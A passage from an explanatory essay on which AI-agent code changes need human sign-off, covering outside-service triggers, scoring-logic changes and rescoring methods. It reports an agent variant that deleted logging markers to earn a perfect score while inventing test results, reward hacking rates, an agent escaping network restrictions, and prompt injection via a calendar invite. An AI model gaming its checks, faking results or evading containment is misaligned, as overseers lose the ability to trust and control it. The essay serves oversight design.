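# Deciding which new AI capabilities need human sign-off: triggers, wording and automated detection

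## What human sign-off on a new capability means

Human sign-off on new capabilities is a rule for overseeing software that AI agents write. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. Most of the agents' changes take effect without anyone reading them, but a small class of changes must wait until a named person approves them. It is hard to choose which changes belong in that class. One kind of rule is a short written list: new dependencies on outside services, changes to the logic that scores the system's work, and channels between AI systems that leave no record.

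Some such rule is needed because of the volume of changes. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, a figure Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's shared code repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post the company published on 15 October 2026. At five minutes a change, reading them all would have taken about 26 people working full-time in May and more than 300 in September.

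These are a company's own numbers, and the company was about to sell shares. Anthropic also conceded in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that lines of code measure quantity over quality. This matters less for review than for claims about productivity, since a reviewer has to read the useless lines too. Anthropic called human code review "a new bottleneck" in the same essay, and there is similar evidence from outside the AI companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that took up AI coding tools at different times. Where firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

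Some of this code runs the agents themselves. Claude Code, the program through which Claude works as a coding agent, contains the tools the model can use and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

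The team no longer tries to have a person review every change. According to @IT, an automated classifier assigns each change a risk tier. Low-risk changes, such as documentation or additions behind a switch, need no human approval once they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes and changes to sensitive areas such as the system prompt need approval from one person, and the riskiest changes need two. (Anthropic was more cautious when it announced its automated reviewer for customers in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, saying the tool would not approve changes because "that's still a human call".) Between June and September the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40%. That is a good result, but it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed. It would not include a change that works smoothly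 but gives an agent a power nobody meant it to have.

Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported, citing the same filing, that Anthropic does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models with full autonomy and no meaningful human oversight or understanding. "Meaningful" is hard to define, and this was already a problem before the volume increased.

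### The 2024 red line

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, held its second session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted it. AI Safety in China reported that 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

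IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Four of them concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators. The other, which bears on sign-off, is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval ...". This covers both exact copies and the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater abilities.

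The sentence requires assistance as well as approval, and a person who clicks a button on work that an agent has finished has arguably given no assistance. It also limits what a system is *able* to do, so a developer could not satisfy it just by pointing out that the system had always asked first. The signatories left the meaning of "improve" open. If a small fix to an agent's own program counts, then the low-risk changes that enter Claude Code without a human approver are hard to reconcile with the red line, even where an engineer asked for the fix. Nearly all of the 30,000 daily changes fall outside the red line if only a new and stronger model counts.

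The signatories called for methods to put the red lines into operation before there was any meaningful risk of a breach, and they placed the onus on developers to show that their systems would not cross them. A follow-up statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, specified that developers should show this to domestic authorities. Developers would still have to guess what counts as a valid approval.

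### *Bare Minimum Mitigations*

In April 2025, Clymer, Duan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to fill the gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a report on a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. They broadened the Beijing red line by adding the words "or other AI systems", so that no AI system should improve itself or others without explicit human approval and assistance. They then observed that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear".

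The workshop agreed on two thresholds and attached two recommendations to each. A company reaches Threshold One when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, which is judged by whether it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research and development than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Clymer and colleagues argued that by that point developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe. They should also have robust tools for detecting agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

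Threshold Two is the point at which agents can bring AI systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using little computing power and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before that point, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. They should also have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical AI software.

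All of this is sensible, but an engineer couldn't use any of it to decide which revision to stop. Clymer and colleagues called the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and wrote that they bind no company or individual. The thresholds could hardly serve as triggers anyway, because each describes the condition of a whole company or a whole technology. Nobody can judge a single revision by how much a company would lose if it laid off half its engineers.

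More than a year later, the question was still open at the policy level. In a 2026 report on automated AI research and development, the think tank IFP proposed that policymakers specify which automated activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It listed the choice of activities among the "complex questions" that remained.

### A ticket service, and the terms

Suppose a company uses AI agents to handle customer support tickets. One agent sorts the tickets and another drafts replies. A scoring routine rates each draft, and the drafts that score well go out to customers. A separate agent maintains the whole service by reading bug reports, editing the code and submitting revisions.

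One day the maintenance agent submits a revision under the title "Support for more languages". It has three parts:

- The service now calls an outside translation service that the company has never used, so the text of customers' tickets leaves the company's machines.
- The scoring routine uses new weights, with less on accuracy and more on how quickly the customer closes the ticket, because translated replies kept failing the old standard.
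- The sorting agent and the drafting agent can pass each other notes through a shared queue that nobody records.

Every test passes. Nothing here need be malicious, and each part has a reason that a busy engineer would accept.

In a sign-off rule, a *capability* is something a software system can do to the world outside its own computation, such as open a network connection or start a program. Writers on AI policy often use the word for a model's skill, as Clymer and colleagues do when they write about catastrophic capabilities. A system can gain a capability in the sign-off sense without its model becoming more skilled, as the ticket service does when it becomes able to send text to the translation company.

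A *capability change* is a revision of code, configuration, prompts, tools or model after which the system can do something it could not do before. The definition includes prompts because a few words in a prompt can matter as much as a few hundred lines of code. Infobae reported that in October 2026 Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions to stop it from recreating existing video games. That edit restricted Claude Code, but an equally short one could give an agent a new tool and tell it when to use it.

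The *approved baseline* is the recorded set of capabilities that people have already accepted for a system. For the ticket service, it might list reading the ticket database, calling the AI model and sending mail to customers. A capability is *novel* when it is absent from the baseline in a way that the sign-off rule names, regardless of how original it is. Machine translation is decades old but would still be novel for this service, while a newly invented way of sorting tickets would not be if it affected nothing outside the service.

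A *trigger* is a stated condition under which a change must wait for a person's approval. *Sign-off* is that approval, given on the record by a named person before the change takes effect. If an engineer reviews the change the next morning, the review may be useful, but it isn't sign-off, because the customers' tickets have already gone to the translation company.

The new scoring weights don't fit these definitions well, because they don't open a connection, start a program or otherwise add a capability in the ordinary sense. They change the standard that every later reply has to meet. If the maintenance agent uses the same scores to judge its own work, they may also change the standard for every later revision. Any case for putting the weights on the list has to rest on these effects.

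The example also shows how the two versions of the red line differ. The Beijing wording probably does not cover the maintenance agent, because the agent is not copying or improving itself. But it may well be improving other AI systems, the two agents that handle tickets, so the broader wording of Clymer and colleagues probably does cover it.

### Approving an action, a change or a release

People use "human approval" for three different decisions, and a good deal of confusion follows from mixing them up.

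A person can approve a single action, with the agent waiting for approval before it runs a command or sends a message. Coding agents long worked this way, though Anthropic has been replacing these requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In the ticket service, each ticket would need its own approval before it could go to the translation company.

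A person who signs off on a new capability approves a change to the system. That approval covers everything the system later does with the capability, perhaps translating many thousands of tickets, without anyone being asked again. These decisions come up less often than approvals of individual actions, but each one has greater consequences.

Sign-off can also mean approving a model's release to the public. Companies make this decision a few times a year, usually after weeks of testing, and governments have focused on it most. Clymer and colleagues (2025) noted that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track models that companies used internally. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that companies often use new models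 for their own research before releasing them. A model can therefore rewrite a great deal of software before anyone has a release to approve. In the ticket service, there may be no release to approve, because the company bought its model months ago and the model has not changed since.

These sign-off rules apply to changes. Only a review at that level lets a person consider the translation service, the new weights and the unrecorded queue together while they are still easy to refuse.

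### Where people divide

People who want a human to decide on some changes largely disagree about how to pick them. Some prefer a fixed list, so that engineers and agents can tell in advance which changes will need sign-off. Others would judge each change by what could go wrong if it failed, which is closer to how Anthropic's risk tiers work. Under that approach, the new scoring weights might pass as a minor adjustment or be held for sign-off as a serious one, depending on which person or system judges them.

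The wording of a list also matters. "New external dependency", for example, is ambiguous if the translation service can be reached through a library that the company approved two years ago for something else. People disagree about whether the three triggers can be worded tightly enough to catch such cases without also catching many harmless revisions.

People cannot search 30,000 changes a day for triggers by hand, so a list of triggers is useful only if software can detect them. The main candidate is static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it to establish what the program could do. Its advocates point out that a network call has to appear somewhere in the code. Sceptics reply that the call can be very hard to find, and that a prompt is not code.

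The deepest disagreement is about how reliable the human reviewer is. A sign-off rule depends on the engineer reviewing the ticket revision to see what is wrong with it and be willing to say no. If she has already approved forty revisions that morning and this one comes with passing tests and a tidy explanation, her approval may add very little protection, even though it is on record.

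## The case for a written list of triggers, beginning with new external API dependencies

An engineer would probably read a revision more carefully if she hadn't already approved forty that morning. A written list of triggers can reduce that number by limiting which revisions need her approval. It also tells developers in advance what needs approval, and it should lead two reviewers of the same revision to the same answer. Outsiders can check afterwards whether the company followed its rule, and software can do most of the work of checking revisions against the list.

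### What people gain from a written list

A good published example is *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, for companies that run agents. It sorts changes to an agent into three tiers. Minor rewording of a prompt needs only automated checks. New tool integrations and structural changes to a prompt need a colleague's review as well as those checks. New categories of tool, greater autonomy, a different model and changes to guardrails (the controls that restrict what an agent may do) need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

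AWS says it is a mistake to treat a small rewording the same as a change that gives an agent access to a new tool, even though each may be a one-line edit. With a written list of triggers, whoever plans "Support for more languages" knows before starting that the translation service will need a reviewer. They can put the service in a separate revision so the harmless parts can go ahead.

AWS also warns against the opposite mistake of requiring sign-off for everything, which creates bottlenecks and encourages people to bypass the process. It adds that approvers without stated criteria make inconsistent decisions. These claims are plausible, but AWS gives no figures for how well the tiers work, and it sells the evaluation tool that it recommends for the automated checks. It also doesn't define a "category" of tool, so the translation service might need approval from one colleague or from several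 approvers. And it puts adjustments to logging in the lowest tier, which seems wrong if the adjustment turns off a record that people rely on.

A list produces consistent answers only if its terms are concrete. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute and University of Oxford study of public agent tools, offers some indirect evidence for this. Stein used a language model to label the tools and asked people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning to check samples. The checkers agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads data, reasons about it or acts on the outside world. They agreed 72% of the time on whether a tool works in a narrow or an open-ended environment. After a correction for chance, agreement was 0.7 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The checkers were not approving changes, so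 this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that people agree more readily about what a tool does than about how open its setting is.

Written conditions also make auditing possible. An auditor can take a few hundred merged revisions, apply the list to each and check for the required approvals. If the rule were only that people must approve serious changes, she would have to argue with the company about what was serious.

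*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related record for AI companies, the "AI permission list", as one of its 14 metrics. The list sets out which actions AI systems may take, such as modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each action, a company would report the default level of human approval needed, if any, and any notable exceptions. The paper rates this as fairly easy, because a company that uses agents already has to make these decisions and only needs to write them down.

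A company could use a permission list, which covers actions, together with a list of triggers, which covers changes. The permission list would supply much of the approved baseline, and the triggers would determine when a person has to revise it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that exceptions may be easy to get and approval may be perfunctory, so the written permissions may not match practice. They also note that the entries must be specific enough to be meaningful but general enough to compare between companies. They add that a detailed list could reveal a company's weak points, which is a reason to show it to auditors rather than to everyone.

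The last advantage is that software can detect a listed condition much more easily than it can judge seriousness. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical paper on when permission given to an agent should survive changes to the agent, makes a similar distinction. It describes a monitor that checks every action before it takes effect. The monitor can check mechanically whether a permission is still valid and whether it covers the requested effect. Deciding whether the action fits the user's goal may require a judgement about meaning, and a cautious judge will refuse some legitimate actions. Checking for a new network connection is mechanical, since code analysis can often find one.

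### Why outside services come first

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls through which one program uses another. A new dependency on an outside service is the clearest kind of capability change. Stein points out that a model's tendency to misbehave leads to harmful actions only if the model has tools to act with.

The most obvious danger of a new external API dependency is that data leaves the organization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, describes data theft as a combination of permitted reading and a tool that can transmit. The ticket service already had permission to read tickets, and the translation service gives it a way to send their contents out, although neither capability looks alarming on its own.

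Surapani and colleagues also assessed the main families of security mechanism against seven requirements for controlling agents. One requirement was to limit what an agent can do by combining actions it is allowed to take separately, and no family met it more than partially. If later controls are likely to miss a bad combination, it makes sense for a person to review the second capability when it is added.

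An outside service can also return text that contains instructions, and the agent may follow them. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. In the ticket service, the drafting agent reads whatever the translation company returns. The added risk is modest here because the agents already read messages from strangers. It would be larger for a system that had only read the company's own documents.

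A new connection usually needs a credential too, and credentials tend to permit more than the change requires. Anyone who holds a simple API key can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder. OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, allows narrower permissions, but Surapani and colleagues note that these are still coarse. Permission to send email, for example, does not normally specify the recipient or the purpose.

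Finally, a dependency gives someone else control over part of the system's behaviour. The translation company can change its software next month without asking anyone at the ticket company, whereas the ticket company controls changes to code it wrote and runs itself.

### How quickly the tools have multiplied

Agents now have many outside tools to choose from. Stein counted tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call tools that developers package in small programs called MCP servers. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, removed duplicates and entries that were not real servers, and found 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of tools rose 36-fold, from about 4,888 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026.

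Some of that growth comes from the low starting point. The protocol was two months old in January 2025, and many of the tools may be old integrations in a new format. Changes in what the tools do are therefore more informative. Tools that act on the outside world, for instance by editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

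Agents are also helping to write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein could detect only assistance that left a label, such as a note crediting a coding agent, so the true share is probably higher.

The usage figures are less reliable than the counts. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called it. Private tools inside companies don't appear at all.

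The wording of a trigger matters because the average server contains about nine tools. A reviewer who approves "one new dependency" may be approving nine operations, including some that nobody requested.

### Wording the trigger

Suppose that the company has approved the translation service and now wants a rule for later changes to its outside connections. Five changes make a useful test:

- The maintenance agent adds a library that formats dates and makes no network calls.
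- The service starts to use a new endpoint on the translation company's host (the named machine it connects to). This endpoint stores texts for later reuse.
- The agent upgrades the library that sends mail, and the new version also reports usage statistics to the library's maker.
- The credential for the mail provider, which only allowed sending, now allows reading the mailbox as well.
- The translation company changes its own tool, while nothing changes on the ticket company's side.

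The simplest draft, "any new external API needs sign-off", works badly. Libraries have APIs too, so someone who reads the rule literally would stop the date library, which can't affect anything outside the service. Reviewers will disagree about whether a new endpoint on a familiar host is a new API. The mail upgrade, the wider credential and the translation company's change all pass without sign-off because they use existing APIs. Needless stops also do harm. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance leads people to run unregistered agents, and then no rule applies to them.

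"Any connection to a host that is not in the approved baseline" is much clearer. Under this wording, the date library doesn't need sign-off. The mail upgrade does because it contacts the maker's host, though an upgrade that only fixes bugs would not. But a host can offer dozens of operations, and the wording treats them all as one, so it misses both the endpoint that stores texts and the wider credential.

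With operations added, the trigger becomes "any call to a host, or to an operation on that host, that is not in the approved baseline", and the storage endpoint now needs sign-off. The company has to describe operations by what they do ("translate text", "store text"), because otherwise the trigger will fire when a provider renames an address. The wider mail credential still passes without sign-off, since no code reads the mailbox yet. By the time some code does, the permission will have been in place for months, and an agent that can write its own commands may already have used it.

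A fuller rule names four things:

> A change needs sign-off if, once it takes effect, the system can contact a host, perform an operation there, use a credential permission or send a class of data that the approved baseline does not list for that connection.

Under this rule, each entry in the baseline is a row with four parts. The row for the translation service might list the translation company's host, the action of translating text, a key that permits only translation, and ticket text without card numbers as the data sent. A change needs sign-off if it would leave the system able to use any row that has not been approved.

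Each row has to keep a host together with the data approved for it. Suppose the company lets the service send attachments to the firm that runs its AI model, but only plain text to the translator. If it kept separate lists of approved hosts and approved data, attachments to the translator would pass, because the translator is on one list and attachments are on the other.

| Change | Any new API | New host | New host or operation | Full row |
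|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library with no network calls | Waits needlessly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| New endpoint that stores texts | Reviewers disagree | Passes wrongly | Waits | Waits |
| Upgrade that contacts a new host | Passes wrongly | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Wider permission on an old connection | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly | Waits |
| Provider changes an approved tool | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly | Passes wrongly |

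The full rule does not depend on the size of a change. A one-word edit to a credential needs sign-off, but an upgrade that replaces thousands of lines may not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a large outside change need not matter if no permission depends on it, while a seemingly small change to configuration or a dependency can matter a great deal.

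The rule is more work, though, since somebody has to write the rows and keep them current. "Class of data" is the hardest part, because customers can type anything into a ticket, including card numbers and medical details. A company that writes "ticket text" in the row has approved all of it. A filter can remove card numbers first, but it will miss some.

AWS notes that people may bypass approval or drop a change if the approver is away for several days, and it recommends passing the request to a backup approver. It also allows automatic approval after a delay for low-risk changes. Automatic approval would defeat the purpose of a trigger, which is to have a person approve the change.

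None of the drafts catches a provider's change to an approved tool. Zhang and Zhang explain why this is hard. Their proof that an agent cannot exceed its permission requires that an action do nothing beyond what the monitor expects. Formally, Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*), where Req(*a*) is the set of effects the monitor understands action *a* to be requesting, and Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects the action really has when the system is in state *S*. A changed tool can break this condition even though the call to it looks the same as before.

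The company can solve part of the problem by adding to the rule that a change in the provider's published description, request format or version counts as a change to the system. A person then reviews the translation tool again if it begins to accept attachments, because its description changes. But if the provider quietly starts keeping the texts it receives, nothing visible changes, so no wording of the trigger will catch it. The company then has to rely on its contract and the provider's honesty.

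### Tool-set drift

Surapani and colleagues use the term *tool-set drift* for the gradual growth in what an approved agent can reach. In their example, an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments. A tool server that changes its descriptions has a similar effect. The agent can do more than people approved, although nobody has deployed new code. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval, or a narrower permission, whenever someone adds a tool, a tool's request format changes or the agent delegates work to another agent.

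In tool-set drift, an agent's permission grows, and the agent may stay within it the whole time. The term is easy to confuse with "tool drift", which *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses to mean that an agent oversteps its permission during a task, for instance by calling a tool outside its authorised set.

Drift is hard to resist because each step is reasonable. The ticket service might gain translation in March, stored texts in May, mailbox access in August and the ability to issue refunds in November. A trigger ensures that a person sees each step. But every approval adds a row to the baseline, so the reviewer in November compares refunds with the service as it stood in October. If the company keeps its earlier baselines, she can also compare the service with what people accepted in March.

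Zhang and Zhang propose a firmer limit. When a user first grants permission, the user also sets a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever have under that grant. If the agent later proposes a set of effects *P*, the monitor can activate only *P* ∩ *B*, the part within the ceiling, and any effects not already active need supporting evidence. Good test results may count as evidence for using more of *B*, but only a new grant from the user can raise *B* itself. Otherwise, an agent that produces its own evidence would help decide how much power it gets.

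For the ticket service, the company could decide in March that the agents may one day send ticket text to several named translators but may never move money. Adding one of those translators would then need no further sign-off, while refunds would need a new grant. This saves reviewers some interruptions and makes people think at the start about how far the system may eventually extend. The ceiling is hard to choose, because setting it too high approves things in advance that nobody has examined, and setting it too low brings back the stream of requests.

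The problem is worse with agents that can extend themselves. An agent can install a plugin, connect a new tool server or rewrite its own system prompt, and Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent that installs a software package gains whatever the package can do. Its permission was then granted to an earlier version of the agent. They suggest that after a significant capability change, someone should have to re-authorize the agent before it continues. They also suggest binding credentials to an agent's exact configuration, and they ask whether agents should be able to extend themselves at all outside controlled test environments.

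If an agent can alter itself without submitting a revision, sign-off has no revision to hold back. The company then needs something like re-authorization, which suspends a permission because the agent holding it has changed.

The proposal is a direction for research, not a tested mechanism, and it leaves "significant" undefined. For outside connections, the four-part rule would define a change as significant if it adds a row. That definition would miss some capability changes, such as access to more of the file system. Zhang and Zhang say this change can make an old permission out of date, but it adds no outside connection.

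### Services that an agent reaches at run time

The dependency trigger's main limit is that it applies only to code changes, and an agent can reach a new service without making one. Suppose the maintenance agent has a command line and is investigating a bug in how Portuguese tickets are handled. It can write and run a single command that sends a ticket to a different translation site. This doesn't change the code, so there is no revision for anyone to stop.

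Tools that make this possible are common. Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months. Servers that could act as well as read made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear use and a clear risk, as Stein points out, whereas a browser can fetch a needed file or a piece of malware. The browser's row in the baseline would have to read "any host, any operation". Once a person has approved that row, the trigger will never stop another connection made through the browser.

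An agent's actions can also become more consequential without a new service or tool. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to publishing its work in a shared repository. The model, the program around it and its list of tools stay the same, but publishing affects other people much more. The trigger would catch this change only if the baseline distinguished publishing from editing and testing.

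A company can catch some of the new dependencies that the trigger would otherwise miss by blocking all network traffic except to hosts on an approved list. An agent that needs a new host must then request an edit to the list, which the trigger can detect. This works only if the block holds, and blocks do fail. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that on 20 September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training got past the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot.

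## Changes to scoring logic as a trigger

Blocking network traffic has no effect on the ticket service's new scoring weights. Whether they belong on a list of triggers depends on how they affect later replies and revisions. Scoring logic means everything that determines the score by which a system accepts outputs or revisions, including tests, weights, thresholds and the prompts for any AI model that acts as a judge.

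A change to the scorer can do more lasting damage than most bugs because it affects every later choice. If the maintenance agent writes a bad date formatter, dates look wrong until someone fixes it. But suppose the agent tries ten revisions each night and keeps the one whose replies score best. It used to keep mostly revisions that made replies more accurate, but under the new weights it will prefer those that get customers to close their tickets quickly, perhaps because the replies are so discouraging that people give up. After a month, the service contains thirty revisions chosen this way, and restoring the old weights won't remove them.

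The company also loses its usual warning. It would normally notice worse replies because the score fell, but now the score may go up.

### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses test scores to guide the search. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark. They began with one simple agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then had four steps:

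1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines its own benchmark logs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark problems, starting with 10 and going up to 200 for the strongest agents.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

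A low score does not keep an agent out of the archive, but it makes the agent less likely to become a parent. The score therefore strongly affects which lineages continue.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public code projects, while the first agent solved 20.0%. Much of this gain seems to be real, because the best agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark that wasn't used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

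Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on a fault in the agent itself. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out what looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers scored each variant from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. The agent's program wrote special markers into the log whenever it used a tool. A variant lost points if those markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call.

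In a run of 150 rounds, one variant scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the code that wrote the markers. The checker then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing results. The agent had instructions not to change the markers. The researchers had also hidden the checking functions from it, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when those functions were visible.

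Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the developers caught this because the archive preserves every change. That is a good reason to keep such a record, although a perfect score after two edits is also fairly easy to notice.

The variant edited its own program, which produced the evidence the checker relied on, and left the checker unchanged. A trigger that covered only "changes to grading code" would have missed this edit.

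### What later systems kept out of reach

Later developers let their agents edit more, but mostly kept the scoring fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the agent could also rewrite the procedure by which it produced new versions. The agent could not rewrite the evaluation or, in the main experiments, change how the system selected parents. They wrote that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify both. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts the fixed evaluation as a limit on the experiments' openness, though a fixed evaluation is an advantage for anyone who has to oversee such a system.

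*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task. The system then grades the agent's answer on data the agent never sees, and it keeps a rewrite only if the average private grade beats the best so far. A rewrite that improves only the public score is therefore not kept.

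In eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving the task's purpose. On a separate family of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for a hand-engineered agent. This is encouraging but comes from a single run, and an agent that cheats about a third of the time still needs a scorer it can't edit.

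Changes to scoring logic need human sign-off because, as *Recursive Self-Improvement* puts it, "If the agent can edit the evaluator, the score stops being evidence." The essay adds that no public system yet improves its own evaluator without also learning to game it. Evaluators need improvement, so for now people have to make the changes or at least approve them.

### Changing the work and changing the standard

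*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why such approval matters. It distinguishes between revising an artefact, such as a workflow a system uses for its tasks, and revising the procedure that searches for and approves workflows. In the paper's example, a coding agent saves a repair that bypasses a permission check, and the repair affects later tasks that use it. If the agent instead changes the admission procedure to skip security checks, many unsafe repairs can get in afterwards.

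In the ticket service, the translation feature is an artefact and the scoring weights are part of the admission procedure. The maintenance agent put both in one revision. If the company automatically merges revisions that score well enough, this is a problem because the revision would help set the standard for its own approval.

Gong and colleagues therefore require that approval of changes to evaluators or update procedures stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. Naming an approver is not enough for the ticket company, because a maintenance agent that can edit the file listing the approvers, or the settings that make their approval compulsory, can remove the requirement. They also warn that a second evaluator is not necessarily independent of the first. Two AI judges with similar training may overlook the same fault.

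Their paper is a survey and a framework, and it doesn't test whether separate approval reduces harm. The case for separate approval rests mostly on the reasoning that a check is of little use if the system being checked can switch it off.

### Rescoring under one fixed scorer

An approver needs to know how much of a higher score comes from better work and how much from the new scorer. Gong and colleagues propose comparing successive versions under the same reference evaluator and in the same environment. They write the formula for risk:

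Δ*r*⋆ = *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *J*⋆, *E*⋆) − *r*(*S*ₜ; *J*⋆, *E*⋆)

Here *S*ₜ is the system before the update and *S*ₜ₊₁ is the system after it. *J*⋆ is the fixed evaluator, *E*⋆ is the fixed environment, and *r* is the measured risk for one safety property. A positive result means the measured risk has gone up. The same subtraction works for a quality score, except that a positive result then means quality has improved.

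Suppose the old version of the ticket service scores 60 under the old scorer and the new version scores 75 under the new one. This looks like a gain of 15 points. But the new version scores only 61 under the old scorer. The gain divides as follows:

75 − 60 = (61 − 60) + (75 − 61) = 1 + 14

The service improved by one point under the old standard, and the other 14 points come from the change of scorer. If an AI judge produces the scores, even that one point may be noise, because the judge can score the same reply differently on different days.

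The approver should also ask for the fourth number, which is the old version's score under the new scorer.

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | ? |
| New version | 61 | 75 |

If the missing number is 74, the new scorer just gives higher scores, and the two versions are about equally good under either standard. If it is 60, the new scorer doesn't score the old version any higher, and the revision has made the service much better at whatever the new scorer rewards. The approver then has to decide whether the company wants that. Faster closing might be what it wants, or it might come from customers giving up.

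The old scorer can be wrong. The maintenance agent changed the weights because translated replies kept failing the old standard, which may have scored them unfairly. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reference can lose coverage as new kinds of failure appear. They suggest keeping the earlier reference and rescoring some of the same versions under both the old and new references, so that people can compare results across the change.

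The comparison also works only if the code that writes the records is fixed. The checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed, so rescoring the cheating variant with the original checker would have produced another perfect 2.0. The comparison would have exposed the cheating only if the code that wrote the markers had been treated as part of the fixed evaluator rather than part of the agent.

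Comparing two versions of the service doesn't show how the new scorer will choose among future versions. Gong and colleagues also offer a way to measure this, by comparing the average risk of the revisions a system proposes with the average risk of those it selects. If two equally likely proposals lead to harmful actions in 10% and 30% of cases, their average risk is 20%. If the scorer always picks the riskier one, the average risk of the selected revisions is 30%, ten percentage points higher. Provided the ticket company has kept the revisions it rejected, it could run the new weights over all of last month's revisions and see which would now get through.

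### A draft of the trigger, and its edges

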